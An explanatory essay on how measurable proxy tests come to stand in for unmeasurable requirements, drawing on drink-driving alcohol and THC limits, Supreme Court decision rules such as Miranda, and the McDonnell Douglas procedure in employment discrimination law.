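# Proxy evaluations in place of safety standards, and how they become entrenched

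## What a proxy evaluation is and what counts as entrenchment

A proxy evaluation is a test with a measurable result that an official, a court or a company uses to decide whether something meets a requirement nobody can measure directly, called the underlying standard. For example, a flame test on a wall panel is a proxy for the standard "safe", and a roadside breath test is a proxy for "not impaired". Governments have relied on proxies for medicines, buildings, cars and bonds, and since 2023 AI developers have used them to decide when a model is fit for release.

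A proxy becomes entrenched when people come to treat it as the requirement it stands in for and it becomes hard to replace. Many proxies start as sensible answers to a real difficulty, and a good number remain so. But passing a test can stop being good evidence that the requirement is met, and people used to the test may go on treating a pass as proof.

Drink-driving law illustrates this because it often contains two versions of the same offence. Washington State's statute, as set out in a 2023–24 bill before the state legislature, makes a driver guilty if breath or blood analysis shows an alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher (in grams per 100 millilitres of blood) within two hours after driving. The same section also makes it an offence to drive under the influence of alcohol or a drug, with no numerical threshold.

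The older offence sets no alcohol limit and requires proof of the underlying standard, that the driver was impaired. Police found it hard to enforce. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* (2020), a European history, says it also missed much of the problem, since research had shown by 1960 that modest amounts of alcohol harm driving, and many dangerous drivers were therefore far from drunk. The newer "per se" offence (Latin for "in itself") requires only that the driver's alcohol level reached the limit. *Preventing Impaired Driving* (1999), a review of American measures, explains that this makes convictions easier because prosecutors need no evidence of impairment beyond the reading.

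The per se offence gives officials a decision procedure, a fixed measurement or series of steps that leads to a verdict. They take a sample within two hours, analyse it and compare the result with 0.08. Two officers who disagree about how drunk a driver looked should still reach the same verdict.

The procedure gives no reason to believe that drivers over the limit are impaired and drivers under it are not. That is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result. Because validity belongs to the conclusion rather than the instrument, a laboratory can measure a drug in blood very accurately and the inference that the driver is impaired can still be a bad one. Alcohol and cannabis are a useful comparison because the same law applies the same procedure to both.

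### Why the alcohol limit works

The body eliminates alcohol at a predictable rate, so a breath or blood reading reliably shows how impaired a person is at that moment. *The effects of oral and vaporized cannabis alone* (2022), a trial protocol, gives this as the reason alcohol impairment is much easier to detect than cannabis impairment.

Crash data support the same conclusion. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, collected data from more than 3,000 drivers at crashes in Virginia Beach over 20 months. A week after each crash, researchers returned to the same spot at the same hour and recruited two drivers travelling in the same direction, for a control group of over 6,000. After adjustment for age and gender, drivers with an alcohol level of 0.05 were 2.07 times as likely to crash as drivers with no alcohol,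 and drivers at 0.08 were 3.93 times as likely. At 0.15 the risk was 12 times as high, according to NHTSA's summary, *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk Study*. The relationship between alcohol level and crash risk closely matched the one found in an earlier study in California and Florida. The first good evidence of this kind came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1964.

Blood alcohol is therefore a good proxy, but the choice of 0.08 as the limit is harder to justify from the risk curve, which climbs steadily with no step at that point. *An Evaluation of Data from Drivers Arrested for Driving Under the Influence* (Logan, Kacinko and Beirness, 2016) cites evidence that virtually all drivers are impaired at 0.08. If that is right, few unimpaired drivers are convicted for exceeding the limit, but many impaired drivers fall below it, including those at 0.05, whose crash risk has already doubled. How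 many of each kind of error to accept is a policy choice, and governments differ. *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (Sun, 2026) describes a plan by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs to cut the country's limit from 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres (the same as 0.08) to 30.

### Why blood limits for THC do not

Several American states have copied the alcohol model for cannabis by setting a limit on the blood concentration of THC, the plant's main psychoactive compound. Washington's limit is 5 billionths of a gram per millilitre of blood (5 ng/mL).

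Logan and his co-authors, working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity with ties to American motoring clubs, examined whether arrest data supported any such number. They used data on 602 drivers arrested for impaired driving who had THC as the only drug in their blood, and on 349 drug-free controls. All had taken field sobriety tests, in which a person walks heel to toe along a line, stands on one leg, and has their eyes checked for jerky movement. The researchers then tested how well different THC cut-offs separated people who failed at least one field test from people who passed them all. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people who test above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of unimpaired people who test below it.

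| THC cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 95.0% |

The researchers wanted a cut-off that exceeded 80% on both measures, and none did. Even these figures slightly overstate the test's accuracy, because most of the unimpaired group were drug-free controls, who fall below every cut-off. The published percentages imply that among the cannabis-positive drivers alone, about half of those who failed a field test were over 5 ng/mL, as were about half of those who passed, so the limit separated the two groups no better than chance. The paper concluded that a numerical limit for THC "cannot be scientifically supported".

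This evidence has two weaknesses. Police had arrested all the cannabis-positive drivers, so the study has no data on cannabis users who drove well enough to escape notice. The field sobriety test is also itself a proxy, and the same percentages imply that roughly a third of the drug-free controls failed it.

THC dissolves in fat, so it leaves the blood quickly and collects in the brain and other fatty tissue. According to *Cannabis Use and Car Crashes* (2021), a review, blood levels typically peak above 100 ng/mL while a person is smoking and usually drop below 2 ng/mL within four hours, and the effects fade more slowly than the level does. In the arrests that Logan and colleagues studied, police took the blood on average more than an hour after the arrest. A driver arrested near a hospital will tend to have a higher reading than one arrested in the countryside, only because the blood is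 taken sooner.

The limit can also catch people who are not impaired. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025), in *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol*, told 190 regular users to abstain for at least 48 hours and then tested their blood. About 43% still had detectable THC, which is enough for an offence in a zero-tolerance state; 24% were at or above 2 ng/mL and 5.3% at or above 5. None of these groups drove worse in a simulator than the people below the cut-off. Only ten people reached 5 ng/mL, so that comparison could easily miss a real difference, but the groups at the two lower cut-offs were much larger. The highest reading, 16.2 ng/mL, came from a woman who reported two and a half days without cannabis and drove slightly better than average.

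Cannabis can still impair driving. In the randomized trial *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users’ Perception of Safety* (2022), smoking it clearly worsened simulated driving, and full recovery took four and a half hours. The participants smoked as much as they liked and ended up with very different blood THC levels but similar losses in performance. Some research does find a relation with dose. The overview *Cannabis, Impaired Driving, and Road Safety* (2021) mentions a study in which speed and following distance changed at levels as low as 2 ng/mL. The two findings are compatible because average performance can worsen as THC rises even if a reading is a poor guide to any one driver's impairment, which is what a criminal court has to judge.

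Crash data are of limited help. Lacey's team found no added crash risk from THC after adjusting for age, gender, race and alcohol (an odds ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.22). But they could only compare drivers with and without THC, not drivers at different concentrations, and two thirds of the crashes involved only property damage.

### Rules and standards

The two drink-driving offences also differ in when somebody decides what the law requires. Legal theorists call a law a rule if its content is set before people act, and a standard if a court decides the content afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) draws this distinction and treats a law's complexity as a separate question. "Do not drive at 0.08 or above" is a rule, while "Do not drive while impaired" is a standard, because a judge or jury decides afterwards what counted as impaired in a particular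 case.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains that every rule is a generalization with a justification behind it, and that the two never match exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Schauer argues that an official who treats the age as a rule of thumb, and follows the justification whenever the two conflict, isn't really following a rule. A rule exists only where the generalization resists being set aside even when applying it would not serve its purpose. A police officer enforcing a 55 mile-per-hour limit has no power to excuse a skilled driver at 60, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to judge each case.

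Some laws fall between these two extremes. In Colorado, a jury may infer from a THC level of 5 ng/mL that the driver was impaired, but the driver may present evidence to the contrary.

Schauer calls a rule with this resistance "entrenched", and in his sense a per se limit is deliberately entrenched from its first day. A proxy's entrenchment also includes the test's own resistance to being replaced, long after a legislature could have said which errors it was willing to accept.

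### How a test can decay without anyone noticing

THC limits were a poor proxy from the start. A good proxy can also become a poor one through divergence, in which test results improve or hold steady while the underlying standard is met less well. If drivers switched from alcohol to a sedative that police do not test for, breath readings would improve but the roads would be no safer.

An example shows why divergence is hard to see. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products, of which 100 are unsafe. The test fails 90% of the unsafe products and passes 95% of the safe ones. Makers then learn what the test measures and tune their products to it, without making them safer, until the test fails only half of the unsafe ones.

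| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products that pass (of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe products that pass (of 100) | 10 | 50 |
| All products that pass | 865 | 905 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Five times as many unsafe products now reach the public, and a buyer who relies on the pass mark is nearly five times as likely to get an unsafe one. The regulator sees the pass rate rise from 86.5% to 90.5%.

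Worse, that small rise has an innocent explanation. If the makers had instead fixed 47 of the unsafe products and left the test as sharp as before, about 905 would also have passed, and only 0.6% of those would have been unsafe. The same pass rate fits a market that has become much safer and a market that has become much more dangerous. (Economists know the general pattern, in which a measure fails once people aim at it, as Goodhart's law.)

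To tell the two apart, the regulator needs a way other than the test to find out which passing products are unsafe. Drink-driving law has one, because researchers can count crashes and measure drivers' blood alcohol. Where harm is rare or slow to appear, the regulator may have no evidence except the test.

### Four marks of entrenchment

Four signs show how far a proxy has replaced the requirement it stands for. They let readers compare proxies as different as a breath-alcohol limit, a fire test and a credit rating.

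**A pass ends the inquiry.** In Washington, the state can still prosecute a driver with a blood alcohol reading of 0.07 for being under the influence. Logan and colleagues write from experience that few prosecutions happen below 0.08, but they give no count. If they are right, habit has made passing the test conclusive, as the statute had already done for failing it. The same habit would do more damage with THC, because 70% of the 4,799 cannabis-positive drivers in their larger set of arrests were below 5 ng/mL.

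**People restate the requirement in the test's terms.** The 2003 research review *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* described a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 as "the legal level of intoxication" in most states. That phrase defines a person's condition by a test result. The review also discusses impairment that begins below 0.08.

**Other rules refer to the test.** Washington's separate offence for drivers under 21, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Revised Code of Washington* (2023), covers alcohol concentrations from 0.02 up to "the concentration specified" in the adult law, and THC concentrations above zero up to the adult limit. Some states let police seize a licence on the spot at 0.08. The federal government made a 0.08 limit a condition of certain highway funds, and every state had adopted it by 2005, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Utah’s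 stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026). Each of these links is reasonable on its own but makes the test harder to change.

The alcohol limit clearly has these three marks, and it is still a well-founded test. The marks measure how hard a proxy would be to remove and don't indicate whether it should be removed.

**The test stays in use despite evidence against it.** The THC limits are the clearer case here. In May 2016, when the motoring association AAA (2016) publicized the Foundation's findings, five states had numerical limits, Colorado had its permitted inference, and twelve states forbade any trace. In November 2025, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted six states with per se limits and twelve with zero tolerance. A 2025–26 bill before the Washington State Legislature proposed lowering the alcohol limit to 0.05 but left the THC limit at 5.00. Inertia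 may not be the whole explanation, since Logan and colleagues expected a THC limit to deter a few people, and a legislature might knowingly keep a crude limit for that reason. But Logan and colleagues had also described alternatives, such as roadside saliva tests followed by an examination by a specially trained officer.

Evidence has led states to lower the blood alcohol limit for drivers, though slowly. Early American limits were as high as 0.15, and many states kept a limit of 0.10 for years before every state adopted 0.08. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended 0.05 in 2013. Utah adopted that limit at the end of 2018, and IIHS researchers linked the change to a fall of nearly 9% in alcohol-related crashes over the next four years. As of October 2026, no other state had adopted it.

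## Court-made tests that displaced the legal requirement, 1966–2022

Judges, like legislatures, create proxies. The US Constitution states many of its requirements in a few words, which courts have to turn into tests that a trial judge or a police officer can apply. Berman (2010), in *Constitutional Constructions and Constitutional Decision Rules*, uses freedom of speech as an example. The First Amendment provides only that Congress shall make no law abridging it. The case law has one test for laws that single out speech by its content, a looser one for restrictions on advertising, a multi-part definition of obscenity, and a presumption against stopping speech in advance. Berman's summary leaves out further doctrine on defamation, campaign spending and the speech of public employees. He thinks it very unlikely that the justices who developed this doctrine considered each piece of it part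 of what the First Amendment means.

In 2004 Berman, then a law professor at the University of Texas, had proposed names for the two parts of such doctrine. An "operative proposition" is a statement of what the Court takes the Constitution to mean, and a "decision rule" is an instruction judges follow to determine whether somebody has complied with that meaning. The operative proposition is therefore the underlying standard, and the decision rule serves as a proxy for it, although judges applying the rule usually look for a fact or a justification rather than a number.

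Courts have good reasons to write decision rules. Often the fact that matters is hard to prove. Whether pressure broke a suspect's will during questioning depends on events that only the suspect and the police saw, and they tend to disagree about them. Mistakes also have costs, and a court may prefer a rule that errs in the cheaper direction. And because the Supreme Court hears only a tiny share of the cases that its rulings govern, it needs instructions that lower-court judges across the country will apply in roughly the same way. (*McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which set an order of proof for job discrimination claims, did this for a statute.)

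Like any rule in Schauer's sense, a decision rule will not match its justification exactly. Lawyers call it "prophylactic" if it seems to give individuals more protection than the right itself requires (Caminker, 2001, *Miranda and Some Puzzles of "Prophylactic" Rules*). Other decision rules leave part of a right unenforced.

### Equal protection

Kermit Roosevelt, another law professor who uses Berman's pair of terms, argues in *Constitutional Calcification* (2005) that Supreme Court justices regularly come to treat a decision rule as if it were the Constitution's own requirement once the case law around it has settled. He considers this a mistake with grave consequences for the coherence of the law and for the Court's place among the other branches of government.

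Equal protection is one of the areas he examines, and the law on disability shows how the process can run. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Almost every law treats some people differently from others, so courts take the operative proposition to be that the state must have an adequate reason for the difference.

Judges are badly placed to decide whether there is an adequate reason for restricting, say, who may fit spectacles. For most laws the Court therefore adopted the "rational basis" test. A judge upholds the law if the difference in treatment could rationally serve some legitimate purpose, even one the legislature did not have in mind. The test is deliberately lenient. A law that passes it may still be unfair, because the judge has decided only that a court should not be the one to strike it down.

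In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Court chose the rational-basis test for laws that treat people with intellectual disabilities differently, though it still struck down the city's permit requirement for a group home. It reasoned in part that how the law should treat this group is a difficult, technical question that legislators with expert advice can handle better than judges.

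Congress then passed the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which banned disability discrimination by employers, including states, and let employees sue for damages. Patricia Garrett, a nursing director at a University of Alabama hospital, sued after she took leave for cancer treatment and her supervisor told her that she would have to give up her post. The Fourteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce equal protection through "appropriate legislation", but in *Board of Trustees of the University of Alabama v. Garrett* (2001) the Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had gone too far in letting employees sue states for damages. The majority measured the states' conduct against the rational basis test. It reasoned that a state that refuses to accommodate disabled employees to save money is acting rationally and so does not violate the Constitution, and that Congress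 had therefore found too few real violations to justify these suits.

Judges had adopted the test partly because legislators know more than judges, but it now limited what legislators could do. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that Congress had no reason to adopt presumptions that reflect courts' limitations.

The *Garrett* opinion offers little argument for the step from "courts will not strike this down" to "this is constitutional", as we would expect if Roosevelt is right. This doesn't prove that the majority confused the test with the requirement. The majority may have thought that the Constitution requires only rational treatment here, or it may have used the rational basis test because it wanted a firm limit on Congress's power over the states.

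### Miranda

The argument over the same distinction has been longer and more open in the law of confessions. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody may be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Before 1966, American courts enforced this rule and the general guarantee of due process by examining each confession separately. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) traces the inquiry back to 18th-century English judges, who rejected forced confessions as unreliable. By the mid-20th century, a judge had to decide whether the circumstances had overborne the suspect's will, considering both the suspect's characteristics and the details of the questioning. A 1953 judgment described this as weighing the pressure on the suspect against his power to resist it.

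The Court decided about 30 such cases between 1936 and 1964. In one of the last, it conceded that the line between proper and improper police methods was hard to draw.

*Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) let judges check whether police had given a set of warnings, which is easier than determining whether a confession was compelled. The Court reasoned that custody isolates and pressures a suspect even without violence, so a judge reviewing all the circumstances afterwards could easily miss a compelled confession. It therefore required police to tell anyone in custody four things before questioning: that they have the right to remain silent, that anything they say can be used in court, that they have the right to have a lawyer present, and that they will get a lawyer free if they cannot afford one. If police omit the warnings, prosecutors may not use the answers as part of their main case.

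Courts can establish whether an officer gave four warnings much more easily than whether a suspect's will gave way. But a calm suspect who already knows the law may confess freely without any warning, and a frightened one may hear all four and confess out of fear. The justices in *Miranda* acknowledged that the statements in the four cases before them might not have been involuntary by the traditional standard, but excluded them anyway. They also allowed Congress or the states to replace the warnings with other procedures, as long as these were at least as effective in telling suspects about their right to silence and letting them exercise it.

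In 1968 Congress tried to restore the earlier voluntariness test with a statute known as section 3501. It made a confession admissible in federal court if the suspect gave it voluntarily, and listed five circumstances for the judge to consider. Two of them were whether the suspect had been told about the right to silence and the right to a lawyer, but no single circumstance had to be conclusive, so in effect the warnings were evidence of voluntariness and no longer a requirement.

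*Dickerson* reached the U.S. Supreme Court because the old test and the new one gave different results. A man charged with bank robbery had made a statement at an FBI office. The trial judge excluded the statement because the man had received no warnings, but the appeals court admitted it because he had spoken voluntarily. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by seven votes to two, holding that *Miranda* was a constitutional decision and so Congress could not overrule it.

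The majority in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) declined to say whether it would have adopted the *Miranda* rule itself. It argued that an inquiry into all the circumstances of a confession is harder for officers to comply with and for courts to apply consistently. It added that the warnings had "become embedded in routine police practice" and even in the national culture. The majority thus openly gave the test's entrenchment as a reason to keep it. This is a respectable reason, since police forces had trained their officers in the rule for 34 years and a change would have been disruptive, but it would apply equally to a bad rule that police had followed for as long.

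The voluntariness test still applies when police give the warnings. The majority noted, however, that defendants rarely have a plausible claim of compulsion when the police have followed *Miranda*. That may be because the warnings prevent compulsion, or because courts have largely stopped looking for it once they see that a suspect heard the warnings and agreed to talk.

*Missouri v. Seibert* (2004) gives some support to the second explanation. Four justices observed that warnings followed by a waiver had generally been enough to get a statement admitted, and that few defendants had the stamina to keep arguing that it was involuntary. The police in the case had also tailored their questioning to the test. Using a technique he had learned in training, an officer questioned a woman without warnings until she confessed, gave her a short break, warned her, and had her confess again. He recorded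 only the second interview, so the tape contained warnings, a waiver and a confession in the right order. The Court excluded the second confession too, but only by five votes to four.

*Dickerson* left it unclear whether the Constitution requires the warnings. *Miranda, the Constitution, and Congress*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, doubts that the majority really answered the question. Justice Scalia complained in his dissent that the majority would not say that using a voluntary but unwarned confession violates the Constitution, and could not, because most of its members did not believe it.

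The U.S. Supreme Court answered 22 years later in *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022). A patient at a Los Angeles medical center had accused Terence Tekoh, a nursing assistant, of sexual assault. A sheriff's deputy, Carlos Vega, questioned him at length without giving any warnings and obtained a written apology. Prosecutors used it at trial, but the jury acquitted Tekoh, who then sued Vega for damages under a statute that covers violations of constitutional rights. The justices ruled six to three that the statute did not allow the suit, because an officer who omits the warnings breaks a rule that protects the Fifth Amendment right but does not necessarily violate the right itself.

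To support this, the majority cited twenty judgments from 1973 to 2012 in which the Court had called the *Miranda* rules prophylactic. It also relied on the exceptions the Court had made to those rules, which would have been impossible if an unwarned statement were the same as a compelled one.

| Use of the statement | Compelled statement | Voluntary but unwarned statement |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the prosecution's main case | Barred | Barred, with an exception since 1984 for urgent questions about public safety |
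| To contradict the defendant's own testimony | Barred | Allowed since 1971 |
| To find other evidence for the trial | Barred | Allowed in a 1974 judgment |
| As the basis of a damages claim against the officer | Allowed | Barred since 2022 |

This history only partly fits Roosevelt's account. In 1969 the Court described the use of an unwarned statement as a flat violation of the Fifth Amendment as *Miranda* had construed it. But over time the justices separated the warnings from the right more sharply, which is the opposite of what calcification would predict. The warnings became entrenched in police stations, but they did not replace the Fifth Amendment in the Court's reasoning.

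Separating the warnings from the right against compelled testimony also made the warnings easier to cut back. *Vega* holds that a court-made prophylactic rule should apply only where its benefits outweigh its costs. Judges do not make that calculation before enforcing the right itself. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that a defendant can insist that a court exclude an unwarned confession, which is what people ordinarily mean by a right. If a court wrongly admits the confession and the defendant spends years in prison before winning an appeal, exclusion comes too late to help, and the majority had ruled out damages too.

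### Two tests that the Court gave up

The Supreme Court has sometimes compared an established test with the requirement behind it and found the test inadequate. *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) concerned search warrants, which the Fourth Amendment allows only on "probable cause". Lower courts had drawn a two-part test from two 1960s judgments on warrants based on informants' tips. The police had to show how the informant knew what he claimed to know, and why anyone should believe him.

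In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a Chicago suburb, received an anonymous letter about a married couple. According to the letter, the wife would drive their car to Florida and leave it there for someone to load with drugs, and the husband would fly down and drive it back. Officers confirmed that the husband flew to Florida, went to a hotel room in his wife's name and set off north by car the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The Illinois courts excluded the evidence. The tip failed both parts of the test because nobody knew who had written the letter or how the writer had learned the plan. The Illinois Supreme Court did not think a few confirmed but innocent details could make up for that.

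The US Supreme Court upheld the warrant and abandoned the two-part test. A judge should now consider everything in the application together and decide whether there is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. How the informant got his information and why anyone should believe him still matter, but strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other.

Justice White agreed that the warrant was valid but thought it also satisfied the old test. If he was right, lower courts' rigid use of the test did more harm than the test itself. The dissenters feared that judges would now accept police conclusions too readily. Several states, including Washington and New York, kept the two-part test under their own constitutions.

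The US patent statute at issue in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) bars patents on inventions that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Because many inventions look obvious once explained, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used a test to guard against hindsight. To show that a combination of known elements was obvious, a challenger had to identify some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine them.

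Teleflex had the rights to a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached at a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors both existed already. A trial judge found the combination obvious, but the Federal Circuit overturned the ruling because the judge had not identified a specific enough motivation for combining them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Engineers seldom publish articles about combinations that everyone in the trade finds obvious, so a court that insists on a documented motivation can protect the most obvious inventions. The justices kept the motivation test as a useful aid but ruled that challengers do not always have to meet it.

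The Court could make these changes partly because the requirements were still written down separately from the tests. "Probable cause" is in the Fourth Amendment and obviousness is in the patent statute, and older judgments explained what both meant. A party could therefore compare a test's result in a particular case with the requirement itself and argue that the result was wrong. The Court also had the authority to act alone, since it was revising its own case law in *Gates* and correcting a lower court in *KSR*. Congress, by contrast, tried to abolish the *Miranda* test but lacked the power to do so.

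It also helped that officers had nothing to relearn after *Gates*, because an application that satisfied the old two-part test would almost certainly satisfy the new, looser one.

In both cases the replacement was a broader judgment about all the circumstances, which the Court refused to restore for confessions in *Dickerson* (2000). William Rehnquist wrote the majority opinions in both *Gates* and *Dickerson*. The two can be reconciled because a fixed test is more useful for confessions. A judge who considers a confession has to reconstruct what happened in a closed room from witnesses who contradict each other, while a judge who considers a warrant has the police's evidence in writing before the search.

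### Whether a right exists apart from its tests

Some legal scholars reject the distinction this section relies on, between what a constitutional provision means and how courts implement it. Berman quotes Roderick Hills, who wrote that "pragmatically speaking, the meaning of a constitutional provision is its implementation". Berman credits Daryl Levinson with perhaps the most influential version of the argument, published in 1999. Levinson argued that courts consider the available remedies when deciding how far a right extends, rather than first discovering the pure right and then choosing how to enforce it. *Garrett* makes the position easy to understand. If courts will protect disabled state employees only from irrational treatment, and will not let Congress give them damages for anything more, it means little to say that the Constitution entitles them to greater protection.

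David Strauss also doubted that a clean line separates prophylactic rules from the rest of constitutional law, but he used the point to defend *Miranda*. He argued in a 1988 article that such rules are everywhere, because courts always have to allow for their own mistakes and for the motives of officials. In free speech cases, for example, courts distrust any law aimed at the content of speech because they cannot reliably tell in each case whether officials wanted to suppress an opinion. In his view, if *Miranda* is illegitimate because it goes further than the right itself, so is much settled law.

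Opponents such as Joseph Grano had questioned in 1985 whether federal courts have the authority to make such rules. Justice Scalia, in his *Dickerson* dissent, called the power to impose them on Congress and the states "immense and frightening". Strauss's argument is a good answer to the charge that *Miranda* is an anomaly, but a weaker one to Scalia's objection, since a practice can be common and still lack authority. The majority in *Vega* called *Dickerson*'s claim of authority "bold and controversial" but left *Miranda* in place.

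Berman argues against the pragmatists that distinguishing the Constitution's meaning from the methods judges use to detect violations has practical consequences. If a ruling states what the Constitution means, Congress cannot change it and later judges should hesitate to. If it only sets out a method for detecting violations, Congress may be able to substitute another, and the Court can revise it more freely. The Court's invitation in *Miranda* to find something "at least as effective" makes sense only if the warnings are a means to something else.

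A pragmatist could reply that *Gates* merely replaced one way of implementing the Fourth Amendment with another, since judges also have to interpret "fair probability." That reply is stronger in constitutional law than it would be in traffic law, where researchers can use a simulator to measure how badly alcohol affects someone's driving without reference to any legal limit. No instrument can measure whether questioning compelled a suspect to speak, and the judges who decide what counts as compulsion also write the test for it.

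## Employment discrimination law: procedures treated as compliance, 1964–2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire people, dismiss them or treat them worse at work because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is hard to prove that an employer acted "because of" one of these traits. American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason or none, so a dismissal on its own is little evidence of discrimination, and a court has to work out why the manager ordered it. The Supreme Court responded by creating a procedure, as it had for confessions.

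### Three steps towards a motive

The procedure comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Justice Thomas (2025), in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, recounts how Green, a mechanic, lost his job at the McDonnell Douglas company in a general layoff and joined civil rights protests against it. When the company later advertised for a mechanic, Green applied and it turned him down. The company blamed his part in illegal demonstrations, and Green blamed his race. The Supreme Court gave the trial judge three steps for deciding between them:

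1. The employee makes an initial showing, which lawyers call a prima facie case. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for what it did.
3. The employee gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

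The procedure helps employees who have no direct evidence of discrimination, such as a manager's remark. They seldom know why they lost a job, but the employer does. Once an employee has made the initial showing, which the Court has called "not onerous", an employer that offers no explanation loses the case. If the employer does offer one, the employee can try to disprove it, and evidence that it is false can be enough to win.

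Title VII cases had no juries until 1991, so in 1973 a judge heard all the evidence before ruling, and the steps only organized it. The Court confirmed this limited role in *Postal Service Board of Governors v. Aikens* (1983). Once the employer has given its reason, it no longer matters whether the employee made the initial showing, because the judge can then decide whether the employer discriminated.

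The steps came to serve a different purpose at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial. The judge must decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the employee on all the evidence. Lower courts increasingly did this by going through the steps, and they added detail to each one. Many wanted the initial showing to include a "comparator", a similar colleague from outside the employee's group whom the employer had treated better.

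Florida dismissed Lawanna Tynes, who ran a juvenile detention centre, after a Sunday with an unusual number of incidents, although she had no earlier reprimands in sixteen years of service. Two white superintendents whose centres had also had serious problems kept their jobs. A jury found that Tynes would have kept hers but for her race, and awarded her more than $900,000. On appeal the state argued only that the two colleagues were not similar enough to be comparators, not that the evidence as a whole was too weak. In *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that this might be true but upheld the verdict, because the jury had already decided the question that matters under Title VII, which is whether she was dismissed because of her race. The judges criticised an "all-too-common confusion" in which people treat the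 procedure as a stand-in for that question.

One of them, Kevin Newsom, went further in a separate opinion. In 2019 he had written the court's ruling that a comparator must resemble the employee "in all material respects". The employee in that case failed this test, but a panel of the court then considered her evidence as a whole and found enough for a trial. Newsom now thought that judges had "mistakenly allowed the tool to eclipse (and displace) the rule". Someone with strong evidence of bias could lose before trial because their comparator was imperfect, while someone with a better comparator and little other evidence could go forward. He also called the procedure "quite *Miranda*-esque", because the Supreme Court had set it out without any basis in the statute. He did not try to count the cases courts had got wrong, and he conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the number.

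### A test built on the test

Some appeals courts added a further requirement for employees from majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth corrections agency. She lost a promotion to a lesbian candidate, and the agency then demoted her and gave her old post to a gay man. The appeals court thought her initial showing would ordinarily have been easy to make, but it ruled against her because she had not also shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority.

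Judges in Washington, D.C. invented this requirement in 1981, relying on common sense and their reading of *McDonnell Douglas*. By 2025 five federal appeals courts had adopted or endorsed something like it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), because Title VII protects "any individual" and does not distinguish between majorities and minorities.

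The ruling left the three steps unchanged, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately to question them. He objected that the Court's wording makes employees prove their case when they need only show that there is something for a jury to decide. He also objected that the steps require judges to separate direct from circumstantial evidence, which other civil cases rarely require, and that judges still find the steps confusing after fifty years.

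His remaining objection is easy to check against Title VII, which requires a worker to show only that race or another protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other motives. Suppose a manager dismisses a worker partly for lateness and partly for her race. She has a valid claim, but she may be unable to show that the lateness was a pretext, because it was a real reason. The Court has said that judges should not use the three steps in mixed-motive cases, so a judge has to decide which kind of case it is before anyone has established the motives.

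Thomas had described a case of this sort three months earlier in *Hittle*. The city of Stockton, California, dismissed its fire chief after an investigator listed his attendance at a religious leadership event, on city time and in a city vehicle, among his most serious misconduct. The lower courts ruled for the city because the chief had not shown that its reasons were a pretext for religious discrimination. But he could argue that the stated reasons were themselves evidence of hostility to his religion, and looking for a hidden reason behind them is poorly suited to that argument. Thomas thought the chief probably had enough evidence for a trial, but the Court declined to hear the case.

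### Why the steps have survived

Unlike *Miranda*, this procedure isn't binding at summary judgment. Thomas points out that the Supreme Court has never required judges to use it there, and that they decide almost every other kind of civil case without it. Some appeals courts have already moved away from it. According to Newsom, Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote a 2008 opinion for the D.C. appeals court telling trial judges to skip the initial showing once an employer has explained its decision. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, lets employees rely on any evidence that would allow a jury to find discrimination.

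The Eleventh Circuit also had an alternative, which it called the "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. Newsom found only five published Title VII decisions in which the court had considered it. He blamed inertia and an unattractive name, and admitted he had long regarded it as a trick for saving weak cases. In a later opinion, the court described the three steps and the mosaic as two ways of meeting one standard. But Greenberg Traurig's *Beyond Burden Shifting* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that in December 2025 the court still had to correct a Georgia judge who had "improperly conflated" the two.

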